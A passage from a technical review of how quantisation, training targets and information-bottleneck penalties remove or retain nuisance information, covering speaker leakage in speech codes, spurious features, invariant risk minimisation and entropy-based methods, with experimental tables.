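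Besides the speaker label, the WaveNet decoder receives recent audio, which reveals the voice. When it received less than about 10 milliseconds of this audio, a probe on the conditioning signal identified gender almost 80% of the time and phonemes 55% of the time. With more audio, the probe's accuracy fell to about 60% for gender and rose to nearly 65% for phonemes. Removing the speaker label lowered phoneme accuracy by three percentage points, as expected if the code then had to use bits to encode the voice. Because that comparison covers only phonemes, it does not show how much the label helped remove speaker information from the code. *A Comprehensive Study of Content Representations for Speech Synthesis* (2026) found that a bottleneck alone is not enough, which the next section discusses.

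### Limits of the speech comparison

Chorowski and colleagues scored their probes on the same data they used to train them. A probe can memorise examples, so the phoneme accuracies may be too high. A speaker accuracy near zero is more convincing, because the probe was scored on examples it had trained on. In a separate test on new recordings, a table mapping codes to phonemes was right 58.6% of the time with 256 codes and 64.5% with 32,768.

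The input features also helped the bottleneck by removing some of the nuisance before encoding. The best models used mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, a standard set of speech features that largely discard pitch, instead of the raw waveform. In a comparison with 256 codes, phoneme accuracy was 56% with these features, 54% with a spectrogram and 48% with the raw waveform.

Discarding pitch is a mistake in Mandarin, where it distinguishes words. Chorowski and colleagues tested their codes on a benchmark in which the task is to decide which of two short sounds, such as "get" and "got", matches a third. The table gives the percentage of errors before and after quantisation, both when all the sounds come from one speaker and when they come from different speakers.

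| Language | Training data | Same speaker, before → after | Different speakers, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45 hours | 5.9 → 6.2 | 9.1 → 8.9 |
| French | 24 hours | 6.7 → 7.5 | 11.9 → 11.3 |
| Mandarin | 2.4 hours | 9.9 → 10.8 | 11.0 → 11.9 |

In English and French, quantisation helped slightly when the speakers differed and hurt when the speaker was the same. This is consistent with a code that discards some phonetic detail along with information about the speaker. In Mandarin, quantisation hurt in both cases. The small amount of training data also contributed to the Mandarin errors. Training on all three languages together reduced these errors, but even then quantisation increased them.

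The method requires a speaker label for every training recording because the decoder takes the label as input. The encoder works without a label, so it can process speech from anyone. A later section covers how well it removes voices that were absent from training.

### Speaker information that survives quantisation

A follow-up found much more speaker information left in the codes. Van Niekerk, Nortje and Kamper (2020), in *Vector-quantized neural networks for acoustic unit discovery in the ZeroSpeech 2020 challenge*, trained a similar VQ-VAE with 512 codes and a smaller decoder that also received the speaker's identity. A probe identified the speaker 98.8% of the time before quantisation and still 65.8% afterwards, with over 100 speakers in the training data.

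Several differences could explain the gap between 65.8% and almost zero. The encoder of van Niekerk and colleagues used spectrograms, which keep more pitch information. Their probe also processed each code separately before averaging, so it could learn how often a speaker's recordings use particular codes. A probe that averages the vectors first loses much of that pattern. These frequencies may reveal something about the speaker even when the codes describe only sounds, since people differ in accent and word choice.

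Their second model, VQ-CPC, has no decoder during training. It learns to distinguish the codes that come next in a recording from wrong answers. If the wrong answers come from the same speaker, the voice does not help to find the right one, so training does not reward the model for encoding it. This has much the same effect as supplying the voice to a decoder. The probe identified the speaker 47.4% of the time with wrong answers from the same speaker and 80.3% of the time with wrong answers from a mixture of speakers. Using the mixture also raised errors on the sound-matching test from 13.4% to 36.2%. Without quantisation, but with wrong answers from the same speaker, the probe's accuracy was 99.7%. The lowest speaker leakage in these tests therefore required both quantisation and wrong answers from the same speaker.

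Both models could still change voices. Listeners rated the VQ-VAE's English output 3.49 out of 5 for similarity to the target speaker, although the original speaker could often be identified from its codes. A rival system with a much larger codebook produced clearer speech, with listeners getting 18% of characters wrong in their transcripts, compared with 39% for the VQ-VAE, but it scored only 2.57 for similarity. The extra capacity may have preserved more of the original voice as well as more of the words.

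Recent speech codecs use the same design. *21Codec* (Lindevelt, Verberne and Broekens, 2026) gives its decoder a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that a speaker-recognition network computes from a recording. Training also includes an adversary and random changes to the input's timbre. The code is scalar-quantised and uses 800 bits per second. When the decoder received another person's embedding, listeners rated the output 3.58 out of 5 for similarity to that person, close to the 3.89 for two real recordings of the same speaker.

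The codes themselves changed much less. The accuracy of a new probe choosing among 41,481 speakers fell from 7.36% with an ordinary version of the codec to 5.14%, still about 2,000 times chance. A speech recogniser's word error rate doubled, from 4.7% to 9.5%. Lindevelt and colleagues stopped training early because of the cost, so a longer run might do better. The ordinary version lacked the embedding, the adversary and the timbre changes, so the comparison doesn't show which of them reduced the speaker leakage or raised the word error rate. *SDP-Codec* (2026) probed several codecs designed to separate the speaker from the content and found that one of them, MSRCodec, retained substantial speaker information in the parts of its code for prosody and residual detail.

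## Training target and code size: which of them removes the nuisance

The speech codecs in the last section differed in codebook size, input features and training target, so we cannot use their leakage figures to separate the effect of limiting code size from that of the target. In *A Comprehensive Study of Content Representations for Speech Synthesis*, Torres, Roebel and Obin varied the target and code size while keeping most other things fixed.

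### A generator that does not know the speaker

Torres and colleagues trained the same kind of speech generator on each representation, with no speaker label or other input, so any trace of the original speaker in the output must come from the representation.

The test of whose voice came out used a speaker-verification system, which scores how similar two voices are and accepts them as the same person if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the system wrongly reject more matching pairs and wrongly accept fewer mismatched ones. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where both kinds of error are equally frequent. It was 0.5% for real recordings, while 50% would mean that the system was guessing and couldn't recognise the speaker. A second classifier predicted the original speaker's gender, for which always choosing the more common answer scores 52.9%.

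Most of the representations came from HuBERT, a network pretrained on unlabelled speech that outputs 50 vectors a second. Torres and colleagues trained two quantised models with the same encoder design on HuBERT's frozen features, one to reconstruct the features and the other to transcribe the speech. A third code replaced each HuBERT vector with the nearest of K cluster centres. Word errors in the table are differences between a speech recogniser's transcripts of the original and the generated audio.

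| Representation | Codes | Equal error rate | Gender accuracy | Word errors | Pitch correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT features | Continuous | 1.3% | 98.7% | 0.5% | 0.94 |
| HuBERT clusters | 1,024 | 32.4% | 91.7% | 1.7% | 0.48 |
| HuBERT clusters | 64 | 36.0% | 84.0% | 5.8% | 0.40 |
| Reconstruction | 1,024 | 12.8% | 99.3% | 0.8% | 0.88 |
| Reconstruction | 64 | 20.3% | 98.9% | 1.4% | 0.84 |
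| Recognition, before quantisation | Continuous | 8.6% | 99.0% | 0.7% | 0.83 |
| Recognition | 1,024 | 46.3% | 55.0% | 2.2% | 0.36 |
| Recognition | 64 | 48.4% | 49.5% | 3.0% | 0.34 |

The training target mattered much more than the codebook size. With 1,024 codes, changing the target from reconstruction to recognition raised the equal error rate from 12.8% to 46.3%. Shrinking the reconstruction codebook to 64 codes, which cuts its capacity from 500 to 300 bits per second, raised the rate only from 12.8% to 20.3%.

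But the recognition target alone was not enough to remove the speaker information. Before quantisation, the same model's features gave an equal error rate of 8.6% and revealed the speaker's gender 99% of the time. ContentVec, a continuous representation trained specifically to be independent of the speaker, reached an equal error rate of only 16.3%. A recognition loss neither rewards nor penalises the encoder for describing the voice. Quantisation removed most of the speaker information, as in the 2019 comparison of three bottlenecks.

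The words need far less than 500 bits per second, so the recognition code had room for the voice as well. The voice did not take up that room, probably because recognition training stretches the features in the directions that distinguish sounds. The differences between voices would then be small enough for rounding to remove, as the earlier example of loudness and similar words suggests.

For the cluster codes, which are not trained for a task, reducing the codebook from 1,024 clusters to 64 more than tripled the word errors but raised the equal error rate by less than four percentage points. These codes still hid the speaker better than reconstruction codes of the same size. This may be because clustering treats each vector separately, whereas a trained encoder can spread its description of a constant voice over many codes.

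### Eight numbers instead of 256

Quantisation might help because its output is discrete or because its capacity is small. To test these explanations separately, Torres and colleagues narrowed the recognition model's layer at the quantiser from 256 numbers to 8. Narrowing the layer raised the equal error rate measured before quantisation from 8.6% to 39.7%, and lowered gender accuracy from 99% to 72%. After quantisation with 256 codes, the equal error rate hardly changed, from 46.6% to 46.8%. They conclude that quantisation helps mainly by limiting capacity. Another continuous representation, a list of 40 phoneme probabilities, also had a high equal error rate, at 40.0%.

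Eight continuous numbers stored at 32 bits each could carry 12,800 bits per second. The reconstruction code with 256 entries can carry only 400 bits per second, yet its equal error rate was 15.7%. Nominal capacity therefore predicts leakage poorly when the training targets differ.

The control does not rule out an effect of discreteness, because the narrow features came from a model trained with a quantiser, which pulls them towards the code vectors. It also does not show what a narrow layer does without the recognition target, because Torres and colleagues did not test an equally narrow continuous model trained for reconstruction.

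### The cost in words and pitch

The recognition codes caused word errors of 2.2% to 3.0%, compared with 0.8% to 1.4% for the reconstruction codes. After inspecting examples, Torres and colleagues suggest that the encoder assigns some sounds in fast or unusual speech to the wrong code, and the generator then produces plausible but incorrect words. Reconstruction codes keep enough other detail to avoid most of these mistakes.

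The recognition code also removed most of the pitch information. With 1,024 codes, the average pitch of its output was typically 4.5 semitones from the original, compared with 1.2 for the reconstruction code. The correlation between the original and output pitch contours fell to 0.36 but could not reach zero, because the words partly determine how pitch rises and falls.

Hiding the speaker requires losing some pitch information. In *Reducing Speaker Residual by Considering Pinhole Effect in Voice Anonymization* (2026), a probe identified the speaker from the pitch contour alone 78.7% of the time. Learned prosody features can reveal less. In one of the paper's systems, fine-tuning lowered the probe's accuracy on them from 36.9% to 9.3%.

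### What a fixed verifier can miss

Torres and colleagues say their test gives a lower bound on the speaker information in the code, because the generator may not use all of it and the verifier may not detect all that comes out. They checked the first possibility by tripling the generator's size. The equal error rate went from 36.1% to 34.8% for 256 clusters and from 46.6% to 47.7% for the recognition code, and neither change was significant.

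They did not retrain the verifier on generated speech, and retraining can change the error rate a great deal. In *TVTSYN*, Quamer, Tseng and colleagues (2026) built a voice-changing system whose encoder predicts HuBERT clusters through a layer of 8 numbers and a codebook of 4,096 entries. The equal error rate was 47.6% against an attacker who did not retrain the verifier, but 14.6% against one who retrained it on converted speech. A rate near 50% from a fixed verifier is therefore weak evidence that a code contains no speaker information, although the large differences between codes in the table are still informative.

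Measuring leakage directly from the codes can also underestimate it. *Text-Independent Speaker Verification Using Discrete Audio Tokens* (2026) compares verifiers trained on original recordings (2.21% equal error rate), on audio rebuilt from EnCodec's codes (2.57%) and on the codes themselves (3.38%). The rebuilt audio cannot contain more speaker information than the codes, so the higher error on the codes means the verifier failed to extract some of the speaker information in them.

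### Making the voice useless to the decoder

Two other systems support the conclusion that the training target determines what a small code keeps. *DSA-Tokenizer* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) splits speech into two quantised codes of similar capacity. The first, at 300 bits per second, is trained to transcribe the speech. The second, at 400 bits per second, is trained to help a decoder rebuild the spectrogram when the decoder already has the first code. An extra loss trains the second code to match the speaker's identity.

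A probe identified the speaker 2.35% of the time from the first code and 23.65% of the time from the second. Speech recognisers trained on the codes had a word error rate of 6.28% with the first and 120% with the second (the rate can exceed 100% because a transcript can contain extra words). The second code had enough capacity for the words, but the first already contained them, so repeating them would not have helped the decoder.

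Recognition labels are not essential, however. *Kanade* (Huang, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) trained a code to reconstruct both the spectrogram and the features of a pretrained speech network. The spectrogram decoder also received a single vector summarising the whole recording. A voice is roughly constant throughout a recording, so this vector can carry it while the codes describe what changes. A probe identified the speaker at most 0.3% of the time from the codes and about 79% from the vector.

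The separate vector did not keep speaker information out of the content codes without a tight limit on the code rate. In FACodec and TiCodec, two other codecs with a similar division, the speaker could be identified from the content codes alone 76.8% and 56.2% of the time. They emit 480 and 300 codes a second, compared with 25 or 12.5 for Kanade. They also differ from Kanade in other ways, so the two versions of Kanade give a more direct comparison. Halving the code rate from 25 to 12.5 a second raised the equal error rate of a verifier trained on the codes from 36.2% to 44.1%.

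In a test without the vector, the word error rate of the reconstructed speech rose from 3.5% to 6.1%, presumably because the codes then had to encode the voice too.

### Invariant codes from parallel utterances

A recognition target leaves the voice unrewarded. Wagner, Thallinger and colleagues (2026), in *Content is What Remains*, go further and penalise differences between voices directly. Their method, PINT, fine-tunes HuBERT on groups of recordings in which different people say the same sentence. It first combines three losses:

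- an alignment loss, which matches two recordings in time and penalises the remaining distance between their features;
- a word loss, which pulls the features of the same word together and pushes those of dissimilar words apart;
- a recognition loss, which requires a decoder to predict the phonemes.

Without the word loss, the encoder could satisfy the alignment loss by giving every recording the same features. In a second stage, the model converts one recording in each group into a sequence drawn from 200 codes and learns to produce the same sequence for the others, apart from timing.

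The aim is to bring H(Z|C), the entropy of the code sequence Z given the sentence C, close to zero. For a deterministic code, H(Z|C) equals I(Z;X|C), which is the conditional penalty from the section on the variational information bottleneck with the sentence in place of the label. The same limit on nuisance information therefore applies.

Wagner and colleagues trained new probes to identify the speaker and the emotion. They also trained speech recognisers on the quantised codes.

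| Training | Speaker accuracy | Emotion accuracy | Word errors from codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original HuBERT | 93.1% | 55.4% | 21.4% |
| Recognition loss only, with a separate decoder | 20.1% | 44.2% | 17.9% |
| Recognition loss only, aligned to the frames | 43.0% | 43.1% | 12.0% |
| All PINT losses | 1.2% | 32.1% | 12.1% |
| All losses, with synthetic speech as the parallel recordings | 2.3% | 32.3% | 12.4% |

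The second recognition-only model made about as many word errors as the full method but leaked far more speaker information. The last row shows that people do not have to record the parallel sentences, because a speech synthesiser can produce the other versions of each real recording with little loss of quality. Training on synthetic speech alone raised the word error rate to 18.6%.

The target also lowered the information rate without a change in the codebook. With 200 codes and 50 vectors a second, the limit is 382 bits per second for both HuBERT and PINT. Wagner and colleagues trained identical language models to predict the two code sequences. Their results correspond to about 74 bits per second for HuBERT and 48 for PINT, which is still above Kamper's estimate of 28 for the words alone. Some variation between speakers remained in PINT's codes. After repeated codes were merged, about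 7% of the sequence differed between two recordings of the same sentence, compared with 23% for HuBERT.

### Adding a limit to a fixed target

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, researchers have tested the effect of adding a limit without changing the training target. *Representation Learning in Deep RL via Discrete Information Bottleneck* (Islam, Zang and colleagues, 2023) describes REPDIB, which combines both kinds of bottleneck. REPDIB adds noise and a VIB penalty, then splits the vector into G groups and rounds each group to one of L codes, giving L^G possible combinations.

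In their main tests with distractors, Islam and colleagues trained the encoder to predict the agent's action from the current frame and a later one. This target does not directly reward describing the background, unlike the reconstruction target of latent action models. For four Atari games, they placed a random photograph beside the game in every frame and changed it between episodes. They then froze the encoder and trained a network to choose actions. The scores are averages over five runs, reported with the variation between runs.

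| Game | Without the bottleneck | With the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 11.4 ± 2.7 | 12.8 ± 2.6 |
| Qbert | 879 ± 745 | 1,100 ± 898 |
| Breakout | 19.8 ± 3.1 | 41.8 ± 7.3 |
| Seaquest | 915 ± 126 | 1,058 ± 117 |

The average rose in every game, but the gain was clearly larger than the variation between runs only in Breakout. In simulated control tasks, REPDIB helped when the background contained images or videos, but gave no consistent gain otherwise. Using only one of the two bottlenecks gave less improvement. With changing videos in the background, the two action-predicting targets gave more robust representations than a target that contrasts frames over time.

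Game scores do not measure leakage. Islam and colleagues came closer, using six hours of video of a robot arm moving among nine positions in front of a television and flashing lights. With REPDIB, the error in predicting the time step fell to 0.67 of its value without a bottleneck, while the arm's position remained equally predictable. They interpret this as removal of background noise. However, the background is what distinguishes one time step from another, so a lower error would normally mean that more of it remained, which makes the result hard to count as evidence either way.

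A limit can also remove information the task needs. In a test on recognising human activities from video and wearable sensors, Islam and colleagues quantised the combined features of two existing models. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 69.4% to 57.5% for one model and from 71.8% to 63.2% for the other. When they also quantised each sensor's features before combining them, the first model's score returned to 69.4%.

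### When emotion and accent are part of the content

PINT treats anything that varies between recordings of the same sentence as a nuisance, including emotion. That suits transcription, but a dialogue system may need to respond differently to an angry "fine" and a cheerful one. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) describes a spoken-language model that receives prosody features alongside a transcript. Without the prosody features, its average accuracy at recognising emotion, gender, age and accent fell from 64.8% to 38.1%, but its understanding of the words changed little.

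Discrete codes often lose information about emotion even when they aren't meant to. *Speech Discrete Tokens or Continuous Features* (2025) found that HuBERT's continuous features, especially those from its earlier layers, worked well for recognising emotion, while codes made by clustering the features did poorly. In *AffectCodec*, Shi, Du and colleagues (2026) review evidence that speech codecs degrade emotion even when overall reconstruction quality is high.

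Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion-Aware Quantization for Discrete Speech Representations*, varied the code size by applying up to 24 stages of residual quantisation to the features of three networks. They then tested whether classifiers could still recognise anger, happiness, sadness and neutral speech. Accuracy was much lower with only the first three or four stages and recovered as they added more. In HuBERT and a similar network, WavLM, accuracy fell most for neutral speech, but in emotion2vec, a network pretrained on emotional speech, accuracy for neutral speech stayed fairly stable.

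Emotion2vec kept emotion better at every depth, although each of its stages had only 2 codes, against 1,024 for the other two. The training target again mattered more than the nominal capacity. Zhou and colleagues conclude that strong compression removes emotion disproportionately. However, they compared emotion accuracy with the similarity between original and quantised features, not with word accuracy, so their experiments do not show that emotion is lost before the words are.

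They also changed the codebook's training data while keeping its size fixed. A codebook trained only on angry speech, for example, preserved anger better than one trained on all four emotions, and the gain was largest with few stages. Part of this gain may be an artefact, because such a codebook could make the classifier more likely to label any speech as angry.

A further test avoids this problem by quantising each recording with all four specialised codebooks and choosing the emotion whose codebook reconstructs the features best. With eight stages of 32 codes, this scored up to 1.6 points higher on F1 than a classifier using the continuous features. That classifier scored 0.1 points lower when the features were quantised with an ordinary codebook of the same size, so quantisation at that size did almost no harm to emotion recognition.

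Designers of speech anonymisation systems disagree about whether to keep emotion. Quamer and colleagues suppress it because it can help to profile a speaker, and a classifier recognised the emotion in their output 37% of the time. Two systems entered in a 2024 anonymisation challenge preserved it well enough for a classifier to recognise it 61% and 65% of the time.

Accent is harder to separate from the words, because it changes the sounds themselves. Quamer and colleagues found that the codes of native and non-native speakers in their system still formed separate groups after quantisation, and they attribute this to differences in phonemes and rhythm. Removing accent requires a training target that gives the same code to different pronunciations of the same words. PINT's target does this when its parallel recordings include several accents. Pronunciation-tutoring software built on such codes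 would lose the differences it has to correct.

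## Nuisances that predict the label in the training data

The voice was of little help in transcribing the words in the speech experiments, but other nuisances do help with the task. If most cows in a training set stand on grass and most camels on sand, the background predicts the animal, and a classifier that relies on it will fail on a cow at the beach. The background is then a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but not in general. The invariance theorem does not cover spurious features because it requires the nuisance to be independent of the label.

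### How a penalty can keep the background and drop the animal

Suppose cows and camels are equally common. The encoder receives an often blurred outline that matches the animal 80% of the time and a background that matches it 90% of the time. For a given animal, the outline and background are independent. The table gives the probability of each combination.

| Outline | Background | Cow | Camel |
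|---|---|---|---|
| Cow-like | Grass | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Cow-like | Sand | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Camel-like | Grass | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Camel-like | Sand | 0.01 | 0.36 |

The next table lists the scores of four codes under the objective I(Z;Y) − βI(Z;X), in bits. The last column gives the same classifier's accuracy on new photographs in which only 10% of backgrounds match.

| What Z contains | I(Z;Y) | I(Z;X) | Objective at β = 0.1 | Objective at β = 0.25 | Training accuracy | New accuracy |
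|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline and background | 0.64 | 1.83 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 90% | 10% |
| Outline only | 0.28 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 80% | 80% |
| Background only | 0.53 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 90% | 10% |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

The best of these codes keeps both the animal's outline and the background under the weaker penalty, but only the background under the stronger one. Each feature takes one bit to encode, and the background predicts the label better, so compression removes the outline.

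The penalty on information can also favour the background. Suppose the outline and the background both always match the animal in training, but each animal has two equally common outlines, one standing and one lying down. Copying the outline takes 2 bits and copying the background takes 1, so the background scores higher at any positive β. A flexible encoder could merge each animal's two outlines into one value, but the outline would then only tie with the background.

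*The Predictive-Causal Gap* (2026) describes a linear model in which compression and prediction favour almost the same code. That code mostly represents the environment, so a compression penalty reinforces the bias towards the environment. *Refining the Information Bottleneck via Adversarial Information Separation* (2026) describes a similar problem with subtle cues. A tight bottleneck discards them and keeps the dominant features, while a loose one lets noise through.

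Testing on held-out photographs from the same collection would not expose the problem. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that relying on a spurious correlation can improve performance on data like the training data. Jaiswal, Brekelmans and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery and Separation of Features for Invariant Representation Learning*, conclude that methods without nuisance labels cannot remove nuisance features that predict the label, because they have no information about which predictive features are unwanted.

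*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) argues that the amount of data also affects which features a network learns. It treats training as a search for the shortest description of the labels, counting the bits needed to describe the model and to correct its predictions. This measures the complexity of the model rather than the information in a code. If a model that recognises the animal takes 2,000 more bits to describe but saves 0.1 bits per label, it gives the shorter total description after 20,000 examples. With still more data, the shortest description can come from a model that recognises where each photograph was taken and uses the local habits of cows, which fails in a new place. In experiments with handwritten digits that also carried a colour and a watermark, networks changed the features they used in the order the theory predicts.

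### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses training data divided into environments, such as photographs from different countries. It looks for a representation Φ on which one classifier w is the best possible in every environment at once:

minimise Σ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), where w must minimise Rᵉ(w∘Φ) for every environment e

Here Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e. Suppose 90% of images with grass show a cow in one country and 70% do in another. A classifier that uses only the background should then give the label "cow" a probability of 0.9 for grass in the first country and 0.7 in the second. No single classifier is best in both, so the constraint rules out a representation of the background alone. If the outline predicts the label correctly 80% of the time in both countries, a representation of the outline satisfies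 the constraint.

This problem is too hard to solve directly when the model is a neural network. The usual approximation multiplies the network's output by a number w fixed at 1 and penalises the squared gradient of each environment's loss with respect to w. The gradient is zero when slightly raising or lowering the confidence of all predictions would not reduce that environment's loss.

For linear regression, IRM is guaranteed to generalize to new environments if the training environments are numerous and different enough, but it often fails in classification. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) traces this difference to how much the invariant features reveal about the label. These are the features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, and the difference depends on whether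 they contain all the information the input has about the label.

### When the invariant features contain all the label information

Ahuja and colleagues argue that most data sets labelled by people are of this kind, because a person labels a cow by looking at the cow. In their smallest example, an invariant bit a equals the label, and a spurious bit b matches it with a probability above one half that varies between environments. A linear classifier answers 1 when

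w₁a + w₂b ≥ ½(w₁ + w₂)

Any classifier with w₁ greater than the absolute value of w₂ makes no mistakes in any environment. All of these classifiers satisfy the IRM constraint when the loss counts mistakes, and adding environments does not help. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5, for example, the threshold is 0.75, and the classifier is right for all four combinations of the bits. But if b takes the value 2 in a new environment, an input with a = 0 scores 1, and the classifier gets it wrong.

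An entropy penalty solves this problem. If b matches the label 90% of the time, a representation with both bits has an entropy of 1.47 bits, and one with only a has an entropy of 1 bit. Both allow perfect predictions, so the penalty favors the one with only a. A representation with only b also has an entropy of 1 bit, but its predictions are wrong 10% of the time.

Their theorem extends this to linear classifiers with many features. It assumes that each spurious feature is a linear function of the invariant features plus independent, bounded noise. Using a spurious feature adds its noise to the classifier's output, which always raises the entropy. Removing the noise causes no errors, so the classifier with the lowest entropy uses only invariant features.

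The penalty can also make training stop using b sooner. In the two-bit example where b matches 90% of the time, ordinary gradient descent eventually stops using b, but slowly. Ahuja and colleagues prove that by the time training with one strength of the penalty has reduced the weight on b to a thousandth of the weight on a, the ratio under ordinary training is still at least 0.09.

### When they contain only part of it

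The penalty can do harm if the invariant features leave the label uncertain. In another example from the paper, the label indicates whether two invariant bits differ, but noise flips it with probability q. A spurious bit differs from the label with a smaller probability c, which varies between environments. If q is 0.25 and c is 0.1 in one environment and 0.2 in another, the spurious bit predicts the label correctly 90% and 80% of the time, while the invariant pair does so 75% of the time. The spurious bit also takes only one bit to encode, while the invariant pair takes two. An encoder could reduce the pair to one bit by computing whether its bits differ, but that code would still predict the label less accurately than the spurious bit.

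Here invariance is the useful constraint, because the reliability of the spurious bit changes between environments. Ahuja and colleagues therefore combine the two principles. Among the classifiers that satisfy the IRM constraint and have a low enough average error, their method chooses the one whose output has the lowest entropy. Their theorem gives these results:

| Setting | IRM | Entropy penalty alone | Both |
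|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, invariant features contain all the label information | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Linear regression, invariant features contain part of it | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |

Since nobody usually knows which setting applies, they recommend using both.

### What has to overlap between training and use

The support of a feature is the set of values it can take. If the training data has a gap between the cow shapes and the camel shapes, many boundaries fit the data equally well, and nothing shows how to classify an animal that falls in the gap. Ahuja and colleagues prove that no algorithm can then guarantee success in every new environment. They therefore assume that the support of the invariant features contains only values already seen in training, although some values may become more or less common.

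If the training data also covered every combination of invariant and spurious feature values, ordinary training and IRM would both succeed, even with a classifier that partly relies on the background. The entropy penalty has a provable advantage when the spurious features take new values, such as a cow in snow when the training images had only grass and sand. The theorem also applies only to linear classifiers and to inputs that are an invertible linear mixture of the invariant and spurious features. Photographs are not linear mixtures of these features, and recovering the features from a nonlinear mixture is a separate, largely unsolved problem.

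The experiments used neural networks and replaced entropy with the variance of the output, which gives an upper bound on entropy. In two sets of coloured digits, the colour predicted the label in the training data but not in the test data. The other two sets were photographs, and Ahuja and colleagues assume that people labelled them without using the background. The figures are test accuracies in percent.

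| Data set | Ordinary training | Entropy penalty | IRM | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, exact labels | 60.3 | 71.8 | 61.5 | 71.8 |
| Coloured digits, noisy labels | 16.8 | 50.2 | 67.0 | 67.7 |
| Terra Incognita, wild animals | 49.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
| COCO, everyday objects | 22.7 | 31.7 | 18.5 | 25.1 |

The results on the digits agree well with the theory. With noisy labels, the digit's shape gives only part of the information about the label, and the entropy penalty alone did no better than guessing between two classes. On the photographs, the combined method did worse than the entropy penalty alone, which Ahuja and colleagues attribute to tuning for COCO.

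### Counterexamples with a cheaper spurious feature

The guarantee for classification relies on the spurious feature being a noisy copy of the invariant one. *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Deng and Jia, 2022) reverses this relation in its first counterexample, where the invariant feature is the spurious feature plus or minus some noise, and the label is the sign of the invariant feature.

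| Environment | Spurious feature | Invariant feature, equally likely values |
|---|---|---|
| First training environment | −2 | −3 or −1 |
| Second training environment | 2 | 1 or 3 |
| New environment | 1 | −1 or 3 |

In training, both features predict the label perfectly. The spurious feature is constant within each environment, so its entropy there is zero, while the invariant feature has an entropy of 1 bit. The combined method therefore selects the spurious feature, which is wrong half the time in the new environment.

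In the second counterexample, the invariant feature has six equally common values, or 2.6 bits, and the spurious feature has two values in each environment, or 1 bit. The spurious feature's relation to the label reverses in the new environment, so a classifier that uses it is always wrong there. An encoder that could reduce the six values to their sign would produce a tie, as with the two outlines, but a linear encoder can't make that reduction.

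Deng and Jia prove that all the methods above fail whenever a linear classifier can separate the training classes using only the spurious features and those features have lower entropy than the invariant ones. Such separation is easy in high dimensions. When they gave random labels to between 100 and 10,000 random points, in as many dimensions as points, a linear classifier fitted the labels perfectly in all 100 runs.

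### What changed between Example 1 and Example 1S

They also tested three larger examples, each with five invariant and five spurious inputs. In the versions marked S, they applied a random rotation that mixes the ten inputs. The table gives the error on new data after training in one environment. An error of 0.50 is chance level.

| Example | Ordinary training | Entropy penalty | Entropy penalty and IRM | With counterfactual supervision |
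|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 1S | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| 2S | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 3S | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

Example 1 is a version of the cow and camel problem in which the background inputs are a hundred times larger than the animal inputs. Example 1S differs only in that the inputs are rotated, so every input mixes animal and background. When a plain linear classifier replaced the feature extractor and classifier, the entropy penalty gave errors of 0.25 on Example 1 and 0.49 on Example 1S.

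A rotation is reversible, so an exact information bottleneck would treat Examples 1 and 1S identically. The higher error on Example 1S must come from the approximation or the training. When Deng and Jia tried ten settings of the training parameters instead of three, the error on Example 1S fell to 0.09, while the error on Example 1 stayed at 0.23.

They credit the improvement on Example 1 to the lower entropy of the animal features. But these features differ from the background features only in scale, so multiplying them by a hundred would remove the difference in entropy. One would also expect an error near 0.25 from a classifier that gives both cues equal weight, if the test backgrounds match the animals half the time, because it would be right whenever the cues agree and half the time when they disagree. The penalty may therefore have spread the weight over both cues instead of selecting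 the animal.

### Asking for the label of an altered example

The last column of the table shows the remedy that Deng and Jia propose, which needs only one training environment:

1. Train a classifier with the entropy penalty and find the directions of the input that it uses.
2. Take one example and make two altered copies, with these directions set to large negative values in one and large positive values in the other.
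3. Ask a person for the true label of each copy.
4. If the labels are the same, the directions are spurious, so remove them from all the inputs and start again. If the labels differ, keep the classifier.

In the cow problem, this amounts to changing the grass to sand and asking whether the animal is still a cow. In Examples 2 and 3, the entropy penalty had selected spurious features, and asking these questions revealed them. In Examples 1 and 1S, the method kept its first classifier, so the extra supervision changed nothing. A classifier that mixes the two cues would pass this test, because altering the directions it uses also changes the animal. On Example 3S, the method did slightly worse than ordinary training when there were three settings, but its error fell to 0.01 when there were ten.

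On coloured digits with noisy labels, the method reached 60.0% accuracy, compared with 43.8% for IRM with the entropy penalty and 20.4% for IRM alone. Ahuja and colleagues had measured 67.0% for IRM on very similar data, so accuracy can vary more between implementations of the same method than between methods.

### Wrong labels count as signal

Labelling mistakes can make a nuisance useful for predicting the recorded label. Suppose annotators often mark camels on grass as cows. The background then helps predict the recorded label even when the animal is clearly visible, so a sufficient code has to keep information about the background.

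*Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?* compares VIB at β = 0.01 with an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. When 40% of the labels were wrong in a class-dependent way, VIB reached 73.8% accuracy and the ordinary network 77.8%. With 50% random label noise, the ordinary network reached 79.4% and VIB 10.0%, no better than guessing. The second result looks like a failure of training, because the noisy labels still contain over half a bit of information about the true class, and at this β, encoding the class would reduce the prediction loss by much more than it increased the compression penalty. A graph version of the bottleneck declined more gradually. On a network of scientific papers with 40% wrong labels, its accuracy fell from 69.5% after 20 passes through the data to 55.1% after 100, as one would expect if it learned the correct labels first and the mistakes later.

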